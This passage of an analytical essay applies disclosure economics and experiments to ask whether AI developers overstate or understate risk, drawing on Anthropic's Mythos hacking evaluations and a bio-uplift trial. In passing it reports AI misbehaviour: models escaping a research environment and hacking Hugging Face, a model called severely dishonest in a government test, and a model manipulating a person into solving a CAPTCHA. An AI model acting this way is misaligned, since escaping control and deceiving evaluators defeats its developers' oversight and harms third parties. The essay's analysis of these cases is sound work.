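| Montero and Sheth, plain | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| Montero and Sheth, with chat | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Montero and Sheth, hygiene rating | 1.82 | 2.19 |
| Farina and Leccese, one number | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Farina and Leccese, two numbers | 1.87 | 2.58 |

(The hidden averages in the last two rows follow from the published disclosure rates.)

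So unraveling in the laboratory is incomplete. Receivers treat silence as bad news, since they guess well below 3, the average of all the numbers, but their guesses are still too high. The two-number game also suggests that senders may reveal more because they fear scepticism, whether or not receivers are sceptical. With feedback, senders might learn that they could safely have hidden more.

### A sender whose bias is uncertain

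The experiment by Chung and Harbaugh comes closest to the solvent expert's problem. Half of their 80 business students acted as consultants and half as clients. One of two projects, A or B, is worth $10 to the client and the other is worth nothing. The consultant knows which is which, recommends one of them, and is allowed to lie. The client can choose either project or a private alternative worth anything from $0 to $10. An unbiased consultant earns $8 if the client picks either project, while a biased one earns $10 for A and $5 for B. Both earn nothing if the client takes the alternative.

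In two of the treatments, clients knew which kind of consultant they faced. In a third treatment, they knew only that the two kinds were equally likely. The table shows how often consultants made false recommendations in the last five of each treatment's ten rounds.

| Consultant | Does the client know the bias? | Recommends A when B is better | Recommends B when A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Yes | 11% | 10% |
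| Biased toward A | Yes | 41% | 13% |
| Biased toward A | No | 56% | 19% |
| Unbiased | No | 13% | 51% |

When clients were unsure about the bias, biased consultants lied more in favour of A (56%, up from 41%), and unbiased ones recommended B about half the time when A was better, much as Morris's theory of political correctness would suggest. Both changes appeared in all four sessions. The change among biased consultants is less certain, because everyone played the treatments in the same order and these consultants may have had more practice at lying by then. Practice explains the unbiased consultants' behaviour less well, because they had no reason to push B earlier.

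When clients did not know which way the sender was biased, recommendations for A and for B were each right about 66% of the time. A client maximizing average earnings would therefore have accepted either recommendation whenever the private alternative was worth less than $6.60, which is 66% of the time. Clients actually accepted 52% of recommendations for A and 72% of those for B.

Clients were right to be suspicious of A, but they trusted B too much because it ran against the suspected bias. Unbiased consultants were recommending B because it looked less suspicious, and clients do not seem to have allowed for that. Their trust in B stands out because they were too cautious in most other situations. But the evidence comes from only four sessions, and in one of them clients accepted A slightly more often than B. Chung and Harbaugh leave open whether the result reflects a general failure to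 understand unbiased experts' incentives or just a small sample.

Their theory predicts that recommendations in this treatment would be uninformative if consultants did not mind lying. The recommendations were still somewhat informative, probably because many people dislike lying. When it paid to lie, eight of the 40 consultants lied less than a fifth of the time, and seven lied at least four-fifths of the time.

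However, no consultant was ever paid more for B, so clients had to judge only whether a consultant was biased toward A, not which way the bias ran. If instead half the consultants were unbiased, a quarter favoured A and a quarter favoured B, clients would have no reason to trust one recommendation more than the other, and unbiased consultants could tell the truth. Even if every biased consultant recommended the project that paid them more, 75% of recommendations would be right. In this game, as in Li's model of cheap talk, uncertainty about the direction of the bias could make advice more useful than suspicion of bias in one known direction does. Testing this would only require paying some consultants more for B.

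### Telling people about the bias

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. As Chung and Harbaugh summarise it, people did not discount advice enough when they knew the adviser was biased. Advisers also lied more when their bias was disclosed, possibly because disclosure made them feel freer to exaggerate. In *The Paradox of Disclosure*, published in The New York Times, Sunita Sah reports a similar pattern from several of her studies. Disclosure often made advisers more biased, and it made the people they advised more likely to follow biased advice.

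Chung and Harbaugh found the reverse on both points. Their consultants lied less when clients knew about the bias. Clients who knew that a consultant was biased accepted only 45% of recommendations for A, although accepting 68% would have earned them more. Averaged over the two kinds of consultant, about 81% of recommendations were right when clients knew which kind they faced, compared with 66% when they did not.

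One possible reason for the difference is that these clients knew exactly what the consultant earned from each project and saw the outcome of every round. A patient who learns that her doctor has a financial interest in a drug usually has much less information. She may not know how much the interest matters to the doctor and may never find out whether another drug would have worked better.

In the cheap-talk models, disclosure can do harm even though the receiver corrects perfectly for the bias. In the 2005 experiment, receivers corrected too little. Teaching receivers to be more sceptical might help them correct more, but it would not reduce the harm in the cheap-talk models.

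### Readers who would rather believe one answer

In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) studied receivers who want to know the truth but might also prefer one answer to another. In their game, which 464 people played online, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could tell the receiver any range that included it, such as "2 to 4". Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed high and others when he guessed low, and the receiver always knew which. If he heard "2 to 4", he should therefore guess 2 if the sender wanted a high guess and 4 if she wanted a low one.

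Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, where 1 is the sceptical end of the range and 0 is the opposite end. When the numbers had no particular meaning, the average score was 0.64 if senders wanted high guesses and 0.58 if they wanted low ones. Receivers were far from fully sceptical, but they could be sceptical in either direction when they knew which way the sender was biased. Hagenbach and Eduardo Perez-Richet had earlier found that receivers can be sceptical even when the sender's earnings do not simply rise or fall with the guess.

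For other receivers, the number was their own rank in an intelligence test they had just taken, where 1 was the best. The senders did not know this, so they had no reason to flatter the receivers.

- If the sender wanted a high guess, a sceptical receiver had to conclude that he had done well. The average score was 0.69, not significantly different from 0.64.
- If the sender wanted a low guess, a sceptical receiver had to conclude that he had done badly. The average score fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

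A score of 0.5 means choosing the middle of the range. So when the sceptical reading was unwelcome, receivers on average chose a number slightly on the flattering side of the middle, which was also the side the sender wanted. They did this even though they were paid for accuracy. Receivers who did better in the test were more sceptical in general, so scepticism depends on ability as well as motive.

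These receivers knew the sender's aim. If they had not, they could have read a vague message sceptically in two ways, one for each possible bias, and chosen the more comfortable reading by suspecting the sender of the matching bias. They might then have believed what they liked while thinking of themselves as sceptical. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment had that choice.

### How to test silence from a sender of unknown direction

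None of these experiments has both unforgeable evidence and a sender who might be biased in either direction. A small change to Hagenbach and Saucet's game would combine the two. At the start of each round, the computer would decide at random whether the sender earns more from high guesses or from low ones. It would show the sender the result but show the receiver only the odds.

In the simplest version, the sender either reports the exact number or says nothing. If receivers lose money in proportion to the square of their error, the equilibrium guesses after silence are these:

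| Chance that the sender wants a high guess | Guess after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.77 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 4.23 |
| 0% | 5 |

Making the sender equally likely to want a high or a low guess would be a poor test of receivers, because those who ignore the sender's motives and those who reason perfectly would both guess 3 after silence. With odds of 90% and 10%, their guesses would differ. Feedback would also matter, because without it receivers guess about 2.2 after silence even when they are certain that the sender wants a high guess. Their usual lack of suspicion about silence could hide the effect of a small doubt about which way the sender is biased.

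In a second version, senders could name ranges and would have more moderate aims. Half would earn most if the receiver guessed one above the true number, and half if he guessed one below it. An upward-biased sender who saw a 2 and a downward-biased one who saw a 4 could both say "2 to 4" and get the guess of 3 they wanted, like Mezzetti's twins. People might not find this strategy. In Hagenbach and Saucet's game, senders who wanted high guesses mostly said "at least" the true number, and those who wanted low guesses mostly said "at most". If people kept doing this out of habit, they would reveal which way they were biased.

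After each message, the experimenter should also ask receivers how likely they think each direction of bias is. A bad guess alone does not show whether the receiver misjudged the sender's bias or judged it well and drew the wrong conclusion from it. If the numbers being guessed were again the receivers' own test ranks, the answers would also show whether receivers suspect whichever bias makes their own ranks look better.

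## Do AI developers overstate or understate risk?

Companies that build advanced AI know things about their systems that outsiders don't, such as how a model behaved in testing and how often its safeguards failed. Governments, investors, customers and the public have to act on what the companies choose to tell them. The companies are in much the same position as the solvent expert, and outsiders disagree about whether they overstate or understate risk.

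The argument became heated in 2026. In June, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that they had filed preliminary papers for stock market listings. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that both companies were sharpening their warnings at the time, especially about AI systems that could design and train their own successors. In September their chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower development. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, also spoke to researchers who think the leading companies are letting safety fall behind as they race each other.

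### Why they might exaggerate

The simplest charge is that warnings about AI persuade customers to buy it. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September. Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it that way. If so, proof of sincerity would not settle the matter, because a sincere speaker can still gain when listeners overestimate the technology.

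Some critics see AI developers' claims, including their warnings, as a pitch to investors. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling people that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender thinks companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money." Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* reports that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also count doom scenarios as hype. The AI critic Gary Marcus told AFP in June that the two companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). He thought its purpose was to address a public backlash, which makes it closer to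 reassurance than to alarm.

The charge of *regulatory capture* is that a developer uses fear to persuade legislators to adopt a rule that rivals would find harder to meet. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, explains it as a claim that fear will lead to strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, removing competition from start-ups and open-source models.

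Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has made a similar argument. When Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used AI, he told an alarmed senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to Fortune. CFA Institute (2026) quoted him as saying that regulating research and development creates "regulatory capture by big tech."

But LeCun also offers a non-strategic explanation, which is that developers believe their own exaggerations. In April, after Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, he dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion" (Ziyauddin, 2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him calling the industry's belief that today's kind of model leads to superintelligence "a bit of a delusion." A deluded sender may overstate risk without trying to mislead anyone, but, as with Che and Kartik's expert,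 stronger evidence should bring her closer to the receiver's view.

Finally, critics say that talk of future catastrophe distracts legislators and journalists from current harm. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told AFP that "the real danger is not in the future" but in present job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces an older passage in which she objects that arguments about extinction treat harm to poor and marginalised people as unimportant until it also threatens the privileged.

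Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, supports this charge by comparing AI with earlier industries. Tobacco companies met bad news about cigarettes by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of accidents. AI executives did something new by volunteering the worst possible news about their own products. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, notes that some of them called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, just as European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination and deepfakes. None of those executives then stopped work. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission was talking about extinction and praising voluntary rules. The timing fits the charge, but the release of ChatGPT a few months before the call for a moratorium might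 alone have changed what politicians worried about.

### Why they might play risks down

A company that wants to release a model soon needs customers, business partners and outside testers to accept that it is safe enough. Former employees describe how strong this pressure can be. Page Hedley, who joined OpenAI in 2017 as its policy and ethics adviser, presented a plan to avoid a catastrophic arms race between AI laboratories. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Hedley telling the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

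Courts are another audience. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they link to chatbots, and a company in that position would like a jury to think its product was reasonably safe. But disclosing risks to investors can reduce a company's liability. The securities lawyer John Coffee says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once regulators have signed off on a company's risk disclosures, those disclosures limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A company might therefore want to list many dangers in its share prospectus while emphasizing its product's safety in court.

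A company may also fear regulation. Its audience is again legislators, but here it wants them to leave its safety measures voluntary. Much of the evidence for this comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, and no company got more than a C+ overall. On plans to control extremely capable systems, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, with a D+ or a D, and the other six companies failed.

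The reviewers found that all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to certain danger levels. The index also concludes that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, because their leaders' reassuring public messages don't match how the companies do business and lobby. Mistral, a French company, went further and consistently played down the most serious risks.

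The index has its own bias, in a known direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises models that anyone can download and modify. Readers can allow for this by giving more weight to what the reviewers could document, such as a changed pledge, than to the grades.

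The grades also depend on how the reviewers treated silence. The institute sent each company a questionnaire. The five that answered all scored higher than the four that did not, though Z.ai (0.88) scored barely higher than Alibaba (0.87), which did not answer. The silent companies may have been less safe, or the reviewers may have assumed the worst about them, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company that discloses little from one that does little about safety. But every company presumably wants a good grade, so reading silence as bad news makes more sense here than it does for the solvent official.

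Employees who want to speak may face obstacles too. The index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign one, which Alexander reports could have cost him $2 million in shares. A company that wanted to frighten people into buying its product would have little reason to stop employees from voicing their fears. But these agreements cover all criticism, so a company could want one to hide bad management or unpaid bills.

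### Why they might mean it

Alexander argues that the warnings are neither marketing nor a plot, and gives two pieces of evidence that bear on the direction of bias.

People with no commercial stake in AI are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has given a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. His estimate is a stronger claim than the one most of the surveyed researchers agreed to, even though the percentage is no higher than the typical answer, because it covers only outright extinction and only a period of roughly ten years.

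The leaders were also warning about AI before their companies existed. Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in technology. On a podcast in 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped to persuade them to cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

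These statements are good evidence of what the two men believed at the time, since neither had an AI product to sell. They are weaker evidence about the present. Someone who sincerely believed in 2015 that AI would be enormously powerful was more likely than others to start an AI company, and now has a large financial interest in persuading others that he was right. Altman's tone has also changed over time. In late 2023 he said he thought humanity was heading for "the best world ever", and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. His warnings grew sharper again in 2026, which could be because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares or because its models had become far more capable.

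Another reply to the charge of hype is that warning people about AI is terrible marketing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings encourage politicians to call for pauses, which could cut revenue and hurt the share offerings. The investor Gavin Baker also thinks the warnings hurt the industry, and has criticised Amodei for turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to data centres. If scaring people were profitable, other sellers of AI would probably do it too. Yet Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical" when asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical.

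It is hard to say how much the warnings have hurt the developers' business. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, so the warnings did not visibly drive customers away. After Amodei called for a slowdown, there was speculation that underwriters might cut the valuation of Anthropic's shares or postpone the sale, but one of its large investors said that the market knows how to price risk. Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because the safety situation made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". But OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready before 2027, so even an insincere company would have given up little by making the same announcement.

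Employees who resign over safety make a clearer sacrifice. Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. Big Technology points out that critics of AI companies can get podcasts, book deals and advocacy jobs, so the net loss is smaller than the value of the shares. Even so, a former employee no longer gains when the company's share price rises, which removes the motive that Seymour and Marcus suspect.

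The critics have interests too. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun believes that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and he would benefit if investors and legislators agreed with him. Neither LeCun's interest nor Amodei's interest in Anthropic's share price makes their claims wrong.

### Several biases in one company

The motives can coexist because they concern different dangers, audiences and actions.

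| Motive | Audience | Action the company wants | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers | Buy the product | Overstates what AI can do, including harm |
| Raising money | Investors | Buy shares at a high price | Overstates future power, understates legal and political trouble |
| Burdening rivals | Legislators | Pass rules that rivals can't easily meet | Overstates the danger of rivals' models |
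| Distraction | Legislators and journalists | Leave current products alone | Overstates distant risks, understates present harm |
| Early release | Customers and outside testers | Accept the product now | Understates weaknesses in safeguards |
| Liability | Courts | Find that the company took enough care | Understates harm already done |
| Fear of regulation | Legislators | Keep safety measures voluntary | Understates the need for outside control |

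A company could thus overstate how dangerous AI may become while understating how weak its own safeguards are. One reviewer for the index accused companies of something close to this, "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences in the largest risks are marginal. If customers find AI in general frightening but believe one company's AI is safe, they have a reason to choose that company.

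One firm can send both kinds of message. The head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause in development. Google also owns YouTube, and Kayser-Bril reports that experts for YouTube and Meta argued in a recent trial that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Different people made these statements to different audiences, so they needn't be part of a deliberate plan. But a reader who concluded from the first statement that Google exaggerates risk would be badly misled by the second.

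A single label such as "overstater" is therefore unlikely to fit any of these companies. A reader has to ask about each statement separately.

### How past warnings turned out

OpenAI said in 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, but later released it. According to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, nothing happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI's work. Critics often cite this case as proof of exaggeration.

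A harmless release shows that the warning was mistaken or at least overcautious, unless the delay gave people time to prepare. It is weak evidence about the company's motives. Suppose that 30% of a sincere company's warnings come true, because it would rather warn too often than too seldom, and 10% of an exaggerating company's warnings do. A reader who thinks the two kinds of company equally likely should lower the chance of sincerity from 50% to 44% after one false alarm, and to about 7% after ten in a row.

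GPT-4's *system card*, OpenAI's 2023 document on the model's testing and risks, gives a better clue. It contains a widely repeated story in which the model got a person to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the card leaves out the prompts and interventions of the humans who ran the test. The omission makes the model look more independent, and so more alarming. A reader can check this by comparing the published story with the experiment, without knowing what happened later. But it is only one omission, and it could be careless. A thorough check would also count omissions that made a model look safer.

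Many other warnings can't yet be scored. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which means by January 2031 at the latest. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months, or by August 2027. OpenAI expects AI that largely improves itself by March 2028. LeCun calls executives' warnings about jobs "extremely destructive" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*), but a harmful warning can still be accurate.

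Jones reviews years of warnings about lost jobs, extinction and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass." That was no longer quite true when the article appeared in October 2026. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. Jones also says there is no evidence for AI that improves itself. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already produce most of the code at the major AI companies. That is a step towards AI improving itself, though people still direct the work.

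The Hugging Face attack confirms that AI systems can escape their developers' control in a limited way. It doesn't confirm a 10% chance of extinction, and no ordinary track record could. A forecaster who says 10% and one who says 0.1% will look equally accurate unless extinction happens, and then no one will be left to compare them.

### What companies ask of lawmakers

Lobbying offers another test, because a company that warns in public to get rules that burden its rivals should also ask for those rules in private. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblower protection, and The Decoder links Sacks's accusation to that support. OpenAI opposed the same law while warning about the risks of AI. The index's reviewers also criticised OpenAI for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month and for a connection to the political fund Leading the Future.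 They described Google as "largely uncooperative on policy" despite the concerns that the head of Google DeepMind expresses.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 doesn't fit the theory of regulatory capture well. It is consistent with a company that wants to impress customers and investors with its technology but wants legislators to leave it alone. It is also consistent with a sincere company that would prefer one national law to a different law in each state, so a position on a single bill isn't enough to establish OpenAI's motives.

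Anthropic's support for the law fits both capture and sincerity, and so does co-founder Jack Clark's description of Sacks's attack as "perplexing". To tell the two motives apart, one has to look at who would bear the burden of regulation. Amodei says that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a threshold. If the exemptions work as he says, they count against Sacks's claim that Anthropic is trying to shut out start-ups. They count less against LeCun's claim about open-source models, because large companies can release those too, and Amodei wants rules that address their specific risks.

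The weakened pledges are just as ambiguous. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, but it now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The wider pauses that developers called for in 2026 would happen only if companies in several countries stopped together under terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first. A company that didn't believe its own warnings would risk little by making such a proposal. But Amodei has worried about a race between companies since 2017, and someone with that worry could sincerely believe that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

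Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that outsiders don't have to settle whether AI developers overstate or understate risk. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power." One can oppose letting companies police themselves without knowing which way they misstate the danger.

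### A trial with 153 novices

The claim that AI models could help untrained people make biological weapons is one of the few claims about AI risk that can be tested in a controlled experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half could use only ordinary internet resources, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

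The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The forecasters' figures implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish. Only four did, compared with five in the other group. But 69% of the AI group managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

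This counts against any claim that the models of mid-2025 could readily turn novices into virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters' ratio of 2.25 is inside the plausible range for a typical task, although the success rate they expected with AI was far too high.

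The trial also does not show that developers exaggerate. The outside forecasters, who had no models to sell, overestimated the effect too. An honest developer would probably have made the same mistake, so a warning that overstated the effect in this trial would be weak evidence of bias.

For a similar reason, a reader can learn little from who funded the trial. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. A reader who thinks developers gain from fear will probably see the result as going against the funder's interest, while one who thinks they gain from reassurance will probably see it as what they paid for. The trial's design protects against bias better than either guess. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI, and the funders had no authority over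 the design.

The result also dates quickly, because newer models are much more capable and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The safety index found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship models it examined. A new trial could test the developers as well as their models if each company had to publish its own forecast beforehand, alongside those of forecasters with no commercial stake. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly higher than both the independent forecasts and the results would appear to overstate that risk, and one whose forecasts were repeatedly lower than both would appear to understate it.

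## Reading particular AI risk disclosures

If developers published forecasts before every trial, outsiders could score those forecasts. But developers mostly publish other things, such as a decision to withhold a model or a judgement that it is safe enough. Readers can still ask what a company with either bias would have published in the same position, as the table shows for four disclosures from 2026.

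| Disclosure | What an overstater would do | What an understater would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic's Mythos Preview model is very good at hacking | Announce the danger and keep the details back | Release the model with a reassuring report | Anthropic announced the danger and withheld the model, but judged catastrophic risk to be low |
| December: Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in cryptography | Stress how much of the internet depends on it | Stress that there is no immediate threat | The companies did both, and named no algorithm |
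| November: Anthropic compares its Mythos 5.2 model with a threshold for biological risk | Declare the threshold crossed | Declare it not crossed | Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it |
| October: Anthropic assesses its model's bad conduct in a British government test | Dwell on how cunning the model was | Blame the way the test was set up | Anthropic called the conduct severely dishonest |

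A sincere company could have acted the same way in every row, so readers can conclude little from the last column alone. Much depends on how far outsiders could check each disclosure.

### A model that Anthropic would not sell

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix their code before similar models became common.

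Outsiders could check very little of this at first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing them would have been irresponsible. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. But they could describe a few patched flaws in full, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

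For some of the other flaws, Anthropic published *hashes*. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. In practice nobody can recover the document from its hash, but anyone who later gets the document can recompute the hash and check that it matches, and changing a single letter would give a different hash. Anthropic therefore can't write up a new flaw in July and pretend it had the write-up in April. It also can't quietly drop a claim that turned out badly, because readers can count the hashes whose documents it never released. Registering a test in advance has much the same effect. But a hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, or that the flaws Anthropic chose to hash are typical.

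The checkable part contains one small sign of exaggeration. One of the announcement's three examples of what the model had found was a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues added that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit, but the announcement left that out. Anthropic published both accounts on the same day, though, so it was hardly hiding the fact.

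Doubts came quickly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting business, gave the code from Anthropic's public examples to smaller models, and many of them recognised the same flaws. However, as *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* points out, AISLE had told the models where in the code to look and what kind of flaw to look for. Recognising a flaw with those hints is much easier than finding it in a large program.

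Another objection concerns a test in which the model had to turn known flaws into working attacks. According to *Against credulous AI hype*, Mythos fully succeeded 72% of the time, but nearly always by using the same two flaws, which developers had since fixed. Without those two, it succeeded 4.4% of the time. The lower figure is a good reason to doubt the higher one as a general measure of skill. But Anthropic ran the second version of the test itself, which would be odd if it were determined to overstate the model's abilities.

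The best evidence came from outside Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

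Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put together about fifteen such tests in June. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on building attacks from known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had found Mythos no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they used results from an earlier version.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spent on running them. In curl, one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, Mythos found a single minor flaw. Anthropic's claim of a leap is therefore unproven for finding flaws, though well supported for the other skill, and Schneier's flat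 denial also goes further than the evidence.

The disclosures also compare the model's ratings of how serious the flaws were with human ratings. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, confirmed that rating for 62%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Among findings rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model had put 91.5% in the top two categories, and the maintainers had put 51.3% there.

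The samples and measures differ, but agreement with the model's severity ratings falls as the judges become less connected to Anthropic. Maintainers may prefer a lower rating for a flaw in their own code, and Garrity's employer sells data on vulnerabilities, so neither is neutral. Still, a reader should probably discount the model's severity ratings by roughly a third or more. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that about nine in ten of the checked findings are real, because the ledger lists 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicates and only 202 as fixed. That comparison is weaker than it looks because only about 16% of the entries had reached any of these outcomes, and maintainers can reject a bad report much faster than they can fix a real flaw.

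Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, and its *System Card* (2026) makes clear that the company's own safety policy did not require this. That choice proves Anthropic's sincerity only if a company that was exaggerating the risks would have found it too expensive to copy.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it gave up by withholding Mythos Preview. If it lost 5% of its revenue until 9 June, when it released a slightly stronger successor, the loss was about $400 million at the annual rate of $47 billion reported for May. At the $2 trillion valuation under discussion before its share sale, the publicity would have offset that loss by raising the value of the shares by 0.02%. The $100 million of free use is less than a day's revenue, and it introduced large customers to a product that Anthropic planned to charge them for later.

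A company that was exaggerating its model's hacking ability could easily have afforded the lost sales. But the decision is evidence against the opposite suspicion, because a company that wanted people to underestimate that ability would not have announced the decision this way. Giving the model to government testers was a better signal than the lost sales, since Anthropic couldn't control what the testers found.

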